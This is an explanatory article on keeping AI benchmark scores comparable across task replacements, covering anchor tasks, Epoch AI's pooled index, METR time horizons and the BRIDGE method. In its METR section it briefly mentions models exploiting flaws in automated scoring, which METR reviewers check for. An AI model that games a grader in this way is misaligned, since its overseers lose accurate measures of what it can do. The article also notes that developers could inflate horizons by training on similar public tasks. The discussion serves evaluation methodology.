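Suppose a builder replaces 80 tasks of a 100-task benchmark with harder ones and keeps the other 20 as anchors. Ten older models took the old version, and ten newer models take the new one. The builder fits the one-parameter model separately to each set of results. The software sets the average ability of the ten models to 0 in each fit, so the two scales have different zero points. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0.8 on the old scale and −1.4 on the new one. The anchor tasks haven't changed, so the newer models must be 2.2 logits better on average. Adding 2.2 to every ability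 and difficulty on the new scale converts it to the old one.

| | Estimate in its own fit | On the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors, old version | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Anchors, new version | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| The 80 new tasks, on average | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Best older model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best newer model | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The best newer model looks weaker than the best older one before the conversion, but is 1.9 logits ahead after it. Its odds of solving any given task are therefore nearly seven times the older model's.

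Anchors don't all shift by the same amount. If their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.13 with 20 anchors and 0.27 with five. These errors accumulate each time a builder replaces tasks, so after five replacements with 20 anchors each, the standard error between the first and last versions is about 0.3 logits. Anchors should come from the hard end of the old version, because a task that every newer model solves has no finite difficulty on the new scale and so can't link the two versions.

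Leaked anchors make progress look faster than it was. Suppose the newer models saw five of the 20 anchors in training, which makes those five look three logits too easy. If the models really improved by 2.2 logits, the leaked anchors shift by 5.2 and the average shift across all 20 is 2.95. The builder then overstates every newer model's progress by 0.75 logits, or about a third. Anchors are older than the other tasks, so they have had more time to leak.

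A builder can catch a partial leak by comparing the anchors' shifts one by one. In this example, the median shift is still 2.2, and the five leaked tasks stand out. If all 20 leaked, they would shift together and this comparison would miss the leak. A warning sign would be a model that did much better on the anchors than on new tasks of similar difficulty.

AI testers can often rerun last year's model, while exam boards cannot retest last year's students as they were. Running older models on the new tasks, as Sun and colleagues did, links the new scores to the old ones. Leaks cannot distort this link, because those models finished training before anyone wrote the tasks. But companies withdraw old models, and a weak model may fail so many of the new tasks that its score is a poor measure of their difficulty. The link works best with models from just before the tasks were replaced.

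### Pooling many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts whole benchmarks on a shared scale. The version Epoch AI described in mid-2026 combines 41 benchmarks, so that people can compare models released too far apart for any single test to measure both well. The method uses published scores to estimate a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, much as the two-parameter model does for each task, together with one capability value for each model.

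Overlaps between benchmarks let the index compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 20% on an earlier benchmark, and a new model scores 70% on it and 10% on the newest one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the new model is 22 points above the old one, and the newest benchmark's difficulty is another 22 points above the new model. The old model would therefore score about 1% on the newest benchmark, even though it has never been run on it.

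The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. On its method page, Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
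| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The two reference models came out about 14 months apart. At that pace, the leading models would cross the useful range of ARC-AGI in about nine months and of WeirdML in about two years. Progress has since sped up, so both estimates are probably too long for a test released today.

The index describes each model with one number, although models with equal average scores can have different strengths. If a company improves its models mainly at programming, they will rise faster on an index with many programming benchmarks. Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. The scale also needs enough results in the middle range, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that fails every hard benchmark therefore needs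 results on easier ones to get an index score.

Pooling benchmarks limits the damage when one leaks, because each is only a small part of the data. But Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so an old model's score can change without anyone testing it again.

The index can also show whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations, such as those AI systems might cause by speeding up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR calculated this acceleration from scores on AECI, Anthropic's own benchmark index, but cautioned that its cause was uncertain.

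A finding like this depends on the spacing of the scale. If the gap between 150 and 160 represents a smaller real improvement than the gap between 130 and 140, steady progress will look like acceleration. Only the statistical model sets that spacing, and a reader who knows that an AI model scores 155 still doesn't know what it can do.

### Human time as the scale

METR's *time horizon* measures a model's ability in human working time, which is easy to understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Measuring it takes four steps.

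1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.
2. **Run the model.** Each model gets six attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.
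3. **Fit a curve.** If $t$ is the human time in minutes and $p$ is the model's chance of success, METR's original formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

4. **Read off the 50% point.** The left side is zero when $p$ is 50%, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

Each doubling of human time lowers the log of the odds by $\beta$. Take a model with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 3.45$.

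| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 32 hours | 12% |

This model has a time horizon of two hours, but to succeed 80% of the time it would need to stick to tasks of about 18 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

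METR's first measurements, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon keeps growing at that pace, they will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

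METR's time horizons are only roughly comparable when tasks are replaced without an explicit link, even though an hour is the same unit on any set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows this for the January enlargement, when METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, then reran 14 of its 33 models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones, so changing the tasks widened the gap between the two models by nearly two doublings.

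Some of that change is noise, because both estimates have wide intervals. But the doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 to 131 days, and METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. GPT-4's estimated horizon was especially sensitive because it lies between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI, so a small change in its success rate moves the 50% point a long way. Nguyen and Fithian, who found this pattern, conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

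METR changed its harness at the same time, which could have distorted the comparison. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks under both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one, but this effect was small compared with the effect of changing the tasks. For the oldest models, such as GPT-3, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones to draw a single trend.

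METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor and the trend is unaffected. The trend would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test that without more data from METR.

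### Why the top of the scale is hard to fill

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, a tester needs some tasks the model usually solves and some it usually fails. Strong models usually fail few of the available tasks. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because almost no tasks were long enough for the model to fail reliably.

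A small set of tasks is also easier to prepare for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell, contained only 14 tasks and that their topics were public. A developer that trained on similar problems, even by accident, could raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at other software work.

Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Having three people attempt each of 40 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, takes 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Failed attempts add to the cost without producing a usable time, because METR averages only the successful ones. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and used estimates for the rest. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human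 times in the November set are also mostly estimates. A horizon of 27 hours therefore depends partly on experts' estimates of how long people would take.

The answers to long tasks are often hard to score too. A program can test whether software works, but not easily whether a research plan is worth following. METR asked models to design tests of AI systems that its own researchers might use, and its staff graded the designs. None was good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Such grading takes experts' time, and they may disagree. A benchmark that leaves out tasks like these is cheaper and more precise, but its time horizon describes only tasks with checkable answers.

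Human time may also stop measuring difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra argues that one-hour debugging jobs are hard to divide because each action depends on the one before, while a months-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She expects this to work only in part, since someone still has to plan the division. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a team would take instead, but that would cost even more.

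### Predicting human time from model results

*BRIDGE* describes a way to place tasks on the human-time scale without timing anyone on them. It uses the successes and failures of many models on METR's 170 original tasks and on four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine-learning competitions, professional work and security challenges. Results were available for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, and the paper used them to estimate the difficulty of every task with the two-parameter model.

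They then used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes. The fitted line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. If a task takes 30 minutes, a task one unit harder should take about 68 minutes, and a task two units harder should take about two and a half hours.

The best check is on Cybench, the set of security challenges, because it records how long people took in competitions. For 92.3% of the tasks, the predicted time was between half and twice the recorded time. That range is wide, and the predictions explained only 45% of the variation. Cybench also records the time to the first successful solution, which will usually be shorter than a typical expert's time, while METR averages over several people. Some of the agreement may be luck. SWE-bench Verified sorts its human times into four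 broad bands, and the predicted times rose from band to band as they should.

From these results, the researchers estimate that the 50% time horizon doubles about every six months and that the best models they tested had a horizon of about two hours. They present this as independent support for METR's original estimate of seven months, but it is only partly independent because they used METR's tasks and human times to convert difficulty to minutes.

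BRIDGE is inexpensive and works well with missing data. When the researchers deleted half of their results at random, the estimated difficulties kept almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). But the method is of little use for the hardest tasks. The researchers left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for them are unreliable. To use the method on tasks longer than any METR has timed, a builder would also have to assume that the same line continues beyond the timed tasks.

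The method will also fail on tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. BRIDGE would have predicted long human times for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that people solve in minutes, because models scored near zero on the benchmark in spring 2025. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks and another of economically useful work in which human time predicted AI success poorly. For tasks like these, a benchmark builder has to time people directly.

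### What each option keeps comparable

| Option | What stays comparable | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor tasks | Old and new models on the same kind of task, in logits | Leaked anchors exaggerate progress, and errors grow with each replacement |
| Pooled index | Models that never took the same test, over many years | The points have no everyday meaning, and one number hides different strengths |
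| Human time | Models tested on different sets of tasks, in hours | The level is uncertain, long tasks are scarce, and the method fails where human time does not track difficulty for models |
| Fresh, harder series | Models that took the same version | There is no common scale between versions |

ARC Prize starts a new scale with each version of ARC-AGI. Each version can test something new, and practice on the old puzzles may help less with a new format. However, comparing a score on one version with a score on the next doesn't show how much a model improved.

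Models that took both versions could link their scales, but the link is poor. ARC-AGI-2 is at least 3.6 logits harder than ARC-AGI-1 based on o3's scores, but only about 1.2 logits harder based on GPT-5.6's. Neither estimate is precise, because o3 scored near the floor of ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.6 scored near the ceiling of both tests. The two versions also may not measure quite the same ability. Linking two versions requires models that score between about 20% and 80% on both, and few models do when the new version is much harder.

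The scales agree more on trends than on which model is ahead. BRIDGE notes that Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons rise together across models. But the index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first when BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first, probably because the two draw on different benchmarks. A small lead on any of these scales is therefore weak evidence that a model is better.

For a single benchmark meant to track steady improvement, anchors are the most direct choice because they keep the content the same and show progress in logits. A builder can keep the anchors private and check them for leaks at each replacement. Including a few openly downloadable models among the older ones also helps, since no company can withdraw them and a tester can run them on every later version. A scale based on human time suits readers who want to know what a model can do, if the builder can afford to time people on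 the longest tasks. A pooled index costs a builder nothing extra if others have already run the models on several benchmarks.
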